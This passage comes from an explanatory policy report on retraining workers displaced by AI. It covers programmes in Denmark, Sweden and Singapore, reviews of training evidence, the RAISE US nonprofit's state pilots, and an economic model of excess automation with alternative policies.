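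Few of these workers retrained. Within ten years, about 13% had enrolled in a degree, nearly always a bachelor's programme of around four years, and hardly any took shorter courses. Almost half of those injured between 20 and 25 went into higher education, but only 6% of those in their forties did, and nobody over 50. Tuition is free in Denmark. If officials agree that retraining is likely to lead to a lasting job, an injured worker can get about $2,700 a month while studying, the same as the disability benefit. Otherwise, they can get the ordinary student grant of about $900 a month.

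Some vocational qualifications give direct access to a degree. A carpenter, for example, can enter a degree in construction architecture, whereas a landscape gardener must finish high school first. Humlum and colleagues compared injured workers who had this direct access with those who lacked it. The two groups had similar school grades, family backgrounds and earnings before the accident, and they had similar outcomes after minor injuries that did not force a career change.

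The workers who retrained because they had access ended up earning 25% more than before their injuries. Without access, similar workers went onto disability benefit. The 2025 version in the *American Economic Review* reports the same gain. According to the 2023 draft, the government recovered four times what it spent on retraining, through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. The draft also estimates that the government would gain financially by subsidising retraining for 34% of injured workers in their forties, nearly six times the share who now retrain.

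Humlum and Plato also found, in *Reskilling and Resilience*, that retraining prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and as many again among their partners. Partners were more likely to have a job, and couples were more likely to separate. The researchers interpret this as retraining freeing partners from relationships that had become hard to leave.

These returns would probably be lower for people displaced by AI. Much of the public saving comes from keeping someone off disability benefit until retirement age, whereas a healthy bookkeeper who loses her job would usually find another, even if it was worse. The injured workers also moved from physical jobs to office and professional ones, which are the jobs most exposed to AI. Workers who suffered brain injuries did not go back to study. The study is good evidence that adults in their forties can complete a degree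 and benefit from it, but it provides little evidence about which jobs displaced office workers should move into.

### Sweden: paid time to study in mid-career

Since October 2022 Sweden has paid people to retrain before they lose their jobs. The scheme, *omställningsstudiestöd* (roughly "transition study support"), was part of a deal between unions and employers that also changed the law on dismissals. According to Seim and Fredriksson (2024), workers aged 27 to their early sixties qualify if they have worked for at least 8 of the last 14 years. They must also have worked recently.

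The state replaces 80% of a worker's pay, up to a limit of 5,580 kronor a week in 2025 (about $590 at 9.5 kronor to the dollar). A worker can borrow up to about $370 a week on top. The grant covers up to 44 weeks of full-time study, so it can total about $26,000. Some employees get more through their union agreement. The course must be likely to improve the worker's position in the labour market, and workers under 40 can't use the grant for a course longer than 80 weeks.

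Most recipients earn too much to get the full 80%. CSN's *Studiestödet 2025*, a report by the Swedish student finance agency, puts their average income at 448,900 kronor ($47,000) a year, and at that income the grant replaces about 65% of pay. Half of recipients also take the loan, more than the government had expected.

In 2025, 20,900 people received the grant, 68% more than in 2024. The same share of the US labour force would be about 620,000 people, three times the number who get federal training vouchers. But CSN paid out only about 2 billion of the 4.4 billion kronor set aside for grants. UKÄ, the higher education authority, noted many applications early on, so demand was not the obstacle then. CSN credits the recent growth partly to simpler rules and faster decisions, which let more people start their courses on time.

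The scheme mostly reaches people who are already doing well. *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet* (2024), a research summary from the Swedish policy institute SNS, covers the first two rounds of applications. Applicants were mostly highly educated and worked in occupations where AI was unlikely to replace them. People at greater risk of unemployment were only slightly more likely to apply, and those who received a grant had more education and less risk of unemployment than those turned down by CSN, the student finance agency. In 2025, 86% of recipients studied beyond upper-secondary level.

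This is partly due to the eligibility rules. A grant that requires eight years of work excludes most people with unstable careers, and someone who left school early may not qualify for the courses that others choose. Sweden had a separate grant of about $290 a week for unemployed people with little schooling, but the government abolished it on 1 January 2026. About 3,400 people used it in 2025, and four in ten of them had a short compulsory education or none.

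None of these figures measures what the study support has achieved. A nurse who used it to qualify as a specialist might have studied anyway, on an ordinary student loan. CSN awards grants in the order applications arrive, for as long as the money lasts. If a round runs out, researchers could estimate the effect of the support by comparing people who applied just before and just after the cut-off.

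### The job security councils

Sweden's other unusual institution is the job security council, a body that unions and employers run together to help people move to new work. Employers pay for the councils under collective agreements, and since 2022 the state has reimbursed part of the cost. The councils advise workers, arrange courses, and give CSN an opinion on the courses that study-support applicants choose. Workers without a collective agreement can use a public equivalent run by the government agency Kammarkollegiet.

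Between October 2022 and September 2025 these bodies began helping about 111,000 people who had lost or were about to lose a job, according to Kammarkollegiet's *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet* (2026). They also advised 21,000 who were still employed. Half of the people whose employers were cutting jobs started getting help at least 60 days before their last day at work, whereas some American workers waited nearly a year for trade-adjustment training to begin.

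About half of the people who lost their jobs in such cuts never became unemployed. Among everyone who got help, unemployment rose for six or seven months and was about 20% after a year. Kammarkollegiet presents these figures as descriptive, with no comparison group. Many of these workers would have found a job during their notice period without a council's help, especially those with permanent contracts and long experience. Only 30% of people who needed extra help because of illness avoided unemployment, which probably reflects their health more than the quality of the help.

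### Singapore: credits for every adult

Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, which began in 2015, gave every citizen aged 25 or over a credit of 500 Singapore dollars (about $390) to spend on approved courses. Recipients did not need to have been laid off or to have a work history. The state also subsidises the fees directly.

Singapore spends much more on retraining citizens aged 40 and over than on younger ones. It pays up to 90% of their fees on many courses, compared with about half for most younger people. In 2024 it gave them a further credit of 4,000 Singapore dollars (about $3,100), which they can spend only on courses chosen for their links to jobs. Since 2025 they can also claim an allowance while they take certain full-time courses, worth half of their previous income, up to about $2,300 a month, for a lifetime total of 24 months. For most workers this is less generous per month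 than the Swedish grant, but it can last more than twice as long.

About 260,000 people used their credits in 2024, or very roughly one in ten eligible citizens. Some may have been hurrying to spend an extra credit from 2020 before it expired at the end of 2025, which would have given them less reason to ask whether a course was worth taking.

The original credit also attracted fraud. In one early case, about 4,400 people claimed a total of 2.2 million Singapore dollars for courses they had not taken, or about 500 each, which was the full credit. In 2017 a criminal group used nine companies to claim nearly 40 million Singapore dollars ($31 million) for training employees who did not exist or had not been trained. That money came from employer grants, not personal credits, but in both cases the government was paying for many small courses based on documents and could not check every course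 in person.

To earn a subsidy, a course provider must usually show that the trainee attended at least three-quarters of the sessions and passed an assessment. This discourages people from enrolling and then dropping out, but a high completion rate can also mean that a course is short or easy. The rate also leaves out people who decided they could not spare the time, who may be the ones with the longest hours and lowest pay.

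Singapore's government usually cites participation numbers and surveys in which most trainees say a course helped them at work. Official evaluators can get better evidence by linking course records to contributions to the Central Provident Fund, the compulsory savings scheme, which show what each employee earns. They can then compare trainees with people of the same age, education and past pay. As in Denmark, though, this comparison could be badly wrong.

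A universal credit is especially hard to evaluate because everyone gets the offer. Researchers might be able to use the age limit, as they did for American wage insurance, and compare people just over 40 with people just under 40. But a 39-year-old who knows that a larger credit is coming may put off a course for a year, which would make the comparison exaggerate the effect of the larger credit.

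### What training achieves on average

Three reviews pool evidence from many countries. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 40 programmes. Their average effect on employment was close to that in the American trials. *What Works for Active Labor Market Policies* (Levy Yeyati, Montané and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 studies, all randomised trials. *What Works* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) covers 207 randomised and non-randomised studies, including many from Denmark and Sweden.

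| Review | Effect on employment | When programmes work better |
|---|---|---|
| *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* | 2.6 points | Not covered |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 6.7% (median for vocational training) | Faster growth, lower unemployment |
| Card and colleagues | 1 to 3 points in the first year, 5 to 12 after more than two years (all programme types) | Recessions |

The middle figure is a percentage of the comparison group's employment, so if half of that group had jobs, a rise of 6.7% would be about 3.4 points, close to the first review's figure. Card and colleagues' larger long-run figure fits the evidence from Trade Adjustment Assistance, in which trainees fell behind at first and later overtook the others. Denmark's 21 points after two years is well above all of these averages.

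The reviews also give reason to doubt how much these programmes help mid-career workers. Card and colleagues found smaller effects for older workers and larger ones for women and the long-term unemployed. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' main analysis, results for people over 24 were 19 percentage points less likely to be positive and statistically significant than results for all ages. The average participant in their trials was 28, and about half of the programmes were in poorer countries, so few participants can have been experienced professionals in rich countries.

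They also found that vocational courses did better when they targeted a particular industry or paid trainees while they studied, which supports the case for the American sector programmes. The Inter-American Development Bank's review found that programmes run with private companies also seem more effective, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues found little evidence of this.

### Does training work better when unemployment is high?

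Card and colleagues found larger effects for programmes that ran during recessions, particularly short ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead found that each extra percentage point of economic growth in the year a programme ran made a statistically significant positive result about two percentage points more likely. Higher unemployment made such a result less likely, but that link was statistically significant only in some groups of programmes, including vocational training.

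Card and colleagues looked mostly at rich countries and at how large the effects were, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues counted how often a trial produced a clear success. A small trial can fail to show a clear success even if the programme worked. Neither review assigned programmes to good and bad years at random, and in a slump governments may run different courses, for different people, than they do in good years.

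Timing may explain some of the differences between these findings. People who train during a recession miss few job opportunities, and if the recession is short, they finish as employers start hiring again. This would explain why Card and colleagues found the largest effects in short downturns. It fits less well with the American trial of the Workforce Investment Act, which found no gain from training soon after the 2008 recession, though that recovery was slow.

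Part of the recession effect may also not be real, because trainees are more likely to take jobs from other people when jobs are scarce. If some of those people are in the comparison group, the measured gap between the groups widens even though no more people are working.

The evidence therefore most strongly supports training people at the bottom of a slump that will soon end. If AI permanently reduced hiring in an occupation, people who trained in the same field would have no recovery to benefit from. The gains would depend on trainees moving to occupations that were still growing, as the Danish skills trainees did.

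## RAISE US and the limits of retraining

Danish workers who learned new skills gained because they could move to a different occupation. Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb launched RAISE US, a nonprofit, on 25 June 2026 to find out how Americans displaced by AI could do the same. Raimondo, its chief executive, is a Democrat who governed Rhode Island and then served as President Biden's commerce secretary. Holcomb is a Republican who governed Indiana. They want to avoid a period of "sky-high destabilizing unemployment", Raimondo said in November, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026).

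### What RAISE US does

RAISE US started with more than $500 million in multiyear commitments, out of the $1 billion it hopes to raise. Its main partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), published by the Rockefeller Foundation, which is also a backer. By late October, Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had joined, and commitments had passed $735 million, according to Allen's *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce, wins new corporate funding* (2026).

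The organisation has four functions:

- **State partnerships.** It helps governors tie public training money to whether people find jobs, instead of how many enrol, and to test support such as wage insurance.
- **Employer coalition.** It asks companies to help design pilots that move workers into new roles.
- **Education and training.** It funds courses that use AI and combine study with paid work, including apprenticeships in health care and manufacturing.
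- **Policy Lab.** Its researchers design and test new policies, then recommend the successful ones to governments and employers.

RAISE US will spend most of its budget on pilot programmes, overseen by about 15 staff and consultants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers* (2026). It works mainly through states because they generally control community colleges. Raimondo expects little from Congress in the next few years, but thinks it will eventually copy what has worked in the states.

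Even $1 billion would pay for only about 77,000 training places at $13,000 each, the average cost in the review of 56 trials. With the average employment gain of two to three percentage points, roughly 1,500 to 2,300 more people would be in work. The case for RAISE US therefore depends on what governments learn from its pilots, because they spend far more on training than it ever will.

### The pilots in four states

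Several of the programmes RAISE US supports were running or planned before it existed, as the news outlet SAN reported.

| State | What RAISE US supports | What the state already had |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Arkansas LAUNCH, which uses AI to match students and job seekers with courses and employers | The platform opened in February 2025, with money from Walmart and engineering help from Google |
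| Maryland | A "service year" in fields such as health care, a fund for new ways to help people change careers, and help for displaced workers who start businesses | The service year began in 2023 |
| Connecticut | Courses that teach workers to use AI | A four-year-old scheme linking colleges with technology employers |
| Utah | No specific project at launch | A $10 million "pro-human AI" programme, announced in December 2025 |

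Building on existing programmes saves time, but makes it harder to tell what RAISE US adds. Jane Oates, who ran the Labor Department's training agency under President Obama, pointed out that states as different as Texas and Massachusetts have already found ways to raise private money and train people for local employers. She doubted that Raimondo had looked at their work.

Maryland's service year differs most from ordinary retraining. It gives recent high school graduates a year of experience in understaffed fields, so they get a first job as well as skills. That suits a labour market in which AI's main effect may be on hiring. In November Raimondo said RAISE US would pay for much of the programme.

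The Connecticut plan has weaker support. Hyman and colleagues found smaller gains when workers from AI-exposed occupations trained for other AI-intensive jobs. A course that teaches an accountant to use AI may help her keep her job, but their study did not test that.

Most of the progress since June has been in fundraising and agreements. On 31 July RAISE US and the National Governors Association announced a $1 million partnership to help states develop AI policies. More than 20 new governors take office in 2027, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, wants to offer them policies that other states have tried, according to the association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States' Efforts* (2026). In October, Connecticut officials still described their pilots as future work, according to La Nación's *Connecticut leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI*. No pilot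 appears to have reported results.

### Will the pilots have a comparison group?

RAISE US says it will measure success by whether workers "land and keep good jobs". Without a comparison group, that would be only a placement rate, which wouldn't show how many of those workers would have found jobs anyway.

Its research partners could provide a better test. The Watson School, Brown University's school of public affairs, will work with RAISE US and the research group Opportunity Insights to measure outcomes. Its researchers plan to link trainees to anonymised tax records and match each trainee with "digital twins", people of the same age, sex, race and location whose earnings had followed a similar path. Chetty and colleagues have checked this method against randomised trials. In its announcement, the Watson School did not say which state pilots it would evaluate this way.

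Digital twins would suit a programme for laid-off bookkeepers, who have years of earnings to match, but would suit Maryland's service year much less, because an 18-year-old has almost no earnings history. If the service year has more applicants than places, a lottery would create a comparison group at little cost. Arkansas LAUNCH is harder still to evaluate if anyone in the state can use it, though officials could open new features in some counties before others.

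The evaluators also have ties to the organisation. John Friedman, the Watson School's dean, sits on RAISE US's advisory board with Raj Chetty, who helped develop the method. These ties are less worrying than having no evaluation, and the evaluators could reduce the concern by publishing their plans before any results come in.

### Companies that automate paying for retraining

Amazon is the clearest example of the conflict of interest. Internal documents that The New York Times obtained in 2025 described a plan to automate three-quarters of Amazon's operations and so avoid hiring more than 600,000 people by 2033, according to SAN. Amazon has also paid to train hundreds of thousands of its employees. IBM and Workday, two other backers, have cited AI as a reason for deep job cuts.

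The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* points out that companies that profit from the spread of AI are paying for most of the response to it. They have an interest in remedies that leave them free to automate, such as retraining, rather than a tax on automation. Even without corrupting a study, funders can influence the outcome by paying to test some ideas and not others.

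RAISE US's main answer to concerns about corporate influence is that its Policy Lab takes no corporate money. That protects the people who write its recommendations, but companies can still fund the state pilots that supply their evidence. It is also unclear how the rule applies to foundations whose wealth comes from the same companies, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. RAISE US does not disclose the size of individual donations, so outsiders cannot check how much of the lab's money is independent of both the companies and these foundations.

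Raimondo's other reply is that companies have to take part because "They're the ones who hire people". She has also backed ideas that companies would not like. In a talk that PBS journalists Nawaz and Merchant played back to her, she called for a system in which it is "more expensive to abandon workers than to retrain them". If the Policy Lab tests and recommends a measure that would cost Amazon or Anthropic money, that will be better evidence of its independence than any funding rule.

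### Nobody knows which jobs will last

A training centre has to choose its courses before it knows which jobs AI will change. Forecasts of total job losses don't help it decide whether to train paralegals or physiotherapy assistants, and forecasters disagree about the total. Boston Consulting Group, one of RAISE US's backers, estimated in April that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, according to AP. That is about five times as many a year as Goldman Sachs expects.

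The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* uses radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, to illustrate the danger of targeting aid based on forecasts. People once expected AI to replace radiologists early, so a government might have set up special subsidies that they turned out not to need. It could also have helped young workers and then found that mid-career workers were the ones in trouble. The article concludes that governments should improve general protection such as unemployment insurance, which works without a forecast.

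This objection is strongest against long or ineffective courses. Per Scholas spends about $8,000 a person, and its trainees earned $4,877 a year more than the comparison group, so about 20 months of extra earnings cover the cost. The average programme in the 56 trials costs $13,000 and raises earnings by about $1,000 a year, so covering its cost takes 13 years. A college can make a reasonable guess about demand for workers over the next two years by asking employers whom they are hiring, but that won't tell it about demand 13 years from now.

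From October 2026, a Connecticut law requires companies that file mass-layoff notices to disclose whether AI was the reason. The notices could help by giving early warning of which occupations are shrinking. But they depend on employers' honesty and don't cover people who were never hired.

### Too few good jobs, or none

Retraining does not create jobs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, research has found that a shortage of well-paid jobs for people without degrees limits the long-term success of federal training programmes. If an AI shock left employers with fewer hard-to-fill vacancies, people who completed retraining would mostly take jobs that other applicants would have got.

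A more serious objection is that workers might have no jobs to move to. In the past, machines took over some tasks and people moved to new ones that machines couldn't do. If an AI system can learn a new task as quickly and cheaply as a person can, retraining only delays the problem. Sperling, a former economic adviser to Democratic presidents, distinguishes this possibility from ordinary disruption, in which millions change jobs but enough work remains. Goldman Sachs' chief economist and others expect ordinary disruption followed by a net gain in jobs.

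Anthropic published three scenarios in 2026, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*. In the most extreme, AI outperforms people at the great majority of knowledge work, and nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030. The economy in that scenario grows by 15% a year, while workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. Anthropic sells the technology, and its value to investors depends on AI taking over a lot of work, so its forecasts call for some caution.

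Taken at face value, the scenario describes a shortage of jobs more than of money. If the economy grew by 15% a year for three years while labour's share fell from 60% to 45%, total pay would still rise by about 14% (1.15³ × 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 1.14). The country could afford to support people who lost their jobs, but retraining would not get them new ones. Some might move to care work or skilled trades, where AI has less effect so far, although an influx of workers would push down pay there.

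### Why start anyway?

Slow adoption is one reason to think retraining can keep up. A company that buys an AI system still has to connect it to its records, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Four years after ChatGPT came out, new unemployment claims are close to their lowest since 1969. But past delays may not predict how quickly companies will adopt systems that can do much of the installation themselves, and the employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs is still widening.

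Raimondo argues that the country should build "the infrastructure to be prepared" before it needs it. Retraining all the workers in Goldman Sachs' displacement forecast would cost about $130 billion. A $1 billion set of pilots would pay for itself if it made that spending 1% more effective. If mass displacement never came, the pilots' results would still help people who lose their jobs for other reasons.

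That calculation works only if the pilots produce reliable results and governments act on them. American evaluators have produced several decades of trial results, but federal vouchers still pay mostly for short courses. Sam Manning of GovAI, a think tank, supports the state-by-state approach because it can show what works for different kinds of workers, which is the main gap in the existing trials.

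### The AI layoff trap

Retraining might also affect how many jobs companies automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which competing firms automate more than is good for their own profits, because laid-off workers are also customers.

In the model, N identical firms sell in the same market, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. A person does a task for a wage w, and an AI system does it for a lower cost c. The firm also pays to fit AI into its work, and that cost rises as it moves from easy tasks to hard ones. Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on what these firms sell. The parameter η (eta) is the share of lost pay that a displaced worker recovers, whether from a new job or from payments such as severance. The sales lost when a firm automates one task are therefore

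lost sales = λ × (1 − η) × w

A firm that automates keeps the whole saving, w − c, but bears only 1/N of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for all of them together. An agreement to hold back would not last without enforcement, because each firm earns more by automating regardless of what the others do.

Suppose there are ten firms. A person costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70 before the cost of fitting AI in, which rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products and recover 30% of lost pay.

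Automating one task costs the ten firms 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales. If they acted together, they would count the full $35 and stop when fitting in the next task cost $70 − $35 = $35, at 35% of tasks. Acting alone, each firm counts only its own $3.50 loss and continues until the cost reaches $66.50, at 66.5% of tasks. Averaged over all its tasks, each firm's profit is then $1.16 per task higher than with no automation, compared with $6.13 higher if all the firms had stopped at 35%.

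Retraining works through η, and the next table changes only that number.

| Share of lost pay recovered (η) | Sales lost per automated task | Tasks each firm automates | Best share for all firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $35 | 66.5% | 35% |
| 0.6 | $20 | 68% | 50% |
| 1.0 | $0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.2 | −$10 (a gain) | 71% | 80% |

If displaced workers recover all their pay, automation doesn't reduce firms' sales and the problem of excessive automation disappears. If they find better-paid jobs, automation raises sales, but most of the gain goes to rivals, so firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think displaced workers in most economies recover less than their full pay, because job losses have usually led to large and lasting falls in earnings.

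Retraining closes the gap between the share firms automate and the best share, but it does not reduce layoffs. Firms automate slightly more as η rises because they lose fewer customers. The best share rises towards what firms already do because each layoff does less damage.

The trial results suggest how far retraining could move η. For someone who earned $50,000, the average gain of about $1,000 a year would raise η by 0.02 and cut the gap in the example from 31.5 to 30.6 points. A gain of $5,000, about what Per Scholas achieved, would cut it to 27 points. Year Up's gain of $8,251 in the seventh year would cut it to about 24 points, leaving about three-quarters of the gap.

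Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated task, equal to the lost sales that the firm ignores. In the example, the tax is $35 − $3.50 = $31.50, which would bring each firm back to 35%. The revenue could pay for retraining, and the government could lower the tax as η rose.

The model shows that this trap is possible, but not how large it is. Its numbers are illustrative, and the main version leaves out central banks, which normally cut interest rates when spending falls. Its measure of the loss counts profits and wages but not what buyers gain from lower prices. In the main version, firms make the same amount of goods more cheaply and sell them for less, so some of what the firms lose goes to their customers. A government would want evidence that layoffs in a particular industry were shrinking that industry's own market before it taxed automation there.

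### What the alternatives cover

Most proposals that compete with retraining provide either money during unemployment or a reason not to lay people off. Retraining does neither by itself.

Income support helps people whether or not they can use a training course. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) argues that uncertainty about AI's effects is no excuse for failing to adopt policies that can help workers now. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* reports that unemployment insurance excludes millions of workers whom AI might affect, and recommends combining income support with help finding work. RAISE US wants to let people keep their benefits while they start a business, as Cutter reported in The Wall Street Journal.

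**Employer incentives** act before anyone loses a job. Raimondo has suggested state tax breaks for companies that move workers to new roles instead of laying them off, though some of the money would go to companies that would have kept the workers anyway. RAISE US also plans to test short-time compensation, in which a company cuts everyone's hours instead of some people's jobs, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. This works well in a temporary slump, but it would only postpone layoffs if AI had permanently replaced the work.

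**Basic income**, a regular payment to everyone, would reach people who never had a job to lose, including graduates nobody hired. Raimondo and her colleagues oppose it because they think work gives people more than wages. Another difficulty is the size of the payment. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund worth $7 trillion, which would pay each American $1,000 a year, or 2% of a $50,000 salary. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a basic income protects living standards but does not change how much firms automate, because people receive it whether or not they lose their jobs. Severance and wage insurance do narrow the gap because they replace pay that displaced workers have lost.

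Low unemployment would do the most to address the shortage of jobs. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, argues in *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* for keeping unemployment low and strengthening social insurance, so that workers can leave bad employers. Governments and central banks can pursue low unemployment without knowing which occupations AI will affect, but this would be much harder to achieve if AI could do most new work.

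| Proposal | What it covers that retraining does not | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Better unemployment insurance | Living costs during a job search, whatever the cause | People with little or no work history, unless the rules change |
| Employer incentives | Jobs that still exist | People whom nobody has hired |
| Basic income | People without a previous job, and those who cannot find one | No one, but the payments may be too small to live on |
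| Automation tax | The number of layoffs | People already out of work, unless the revenue pays for their support |
| Low unemployment | The number of vacancies | People whose skills no longer match the vacancies |

Two suggestions for funding these proposals would take the money from the companies that gain most from AI. One would shift taxes from wages to the computing power that AI systems use. Harry Holzer, a public policy professor, raised the possibility of an excess-profits tax if AI companies "start making money hand over fist". He sits on a Google-funded commission on AI and work that Raimondo co-chairs.
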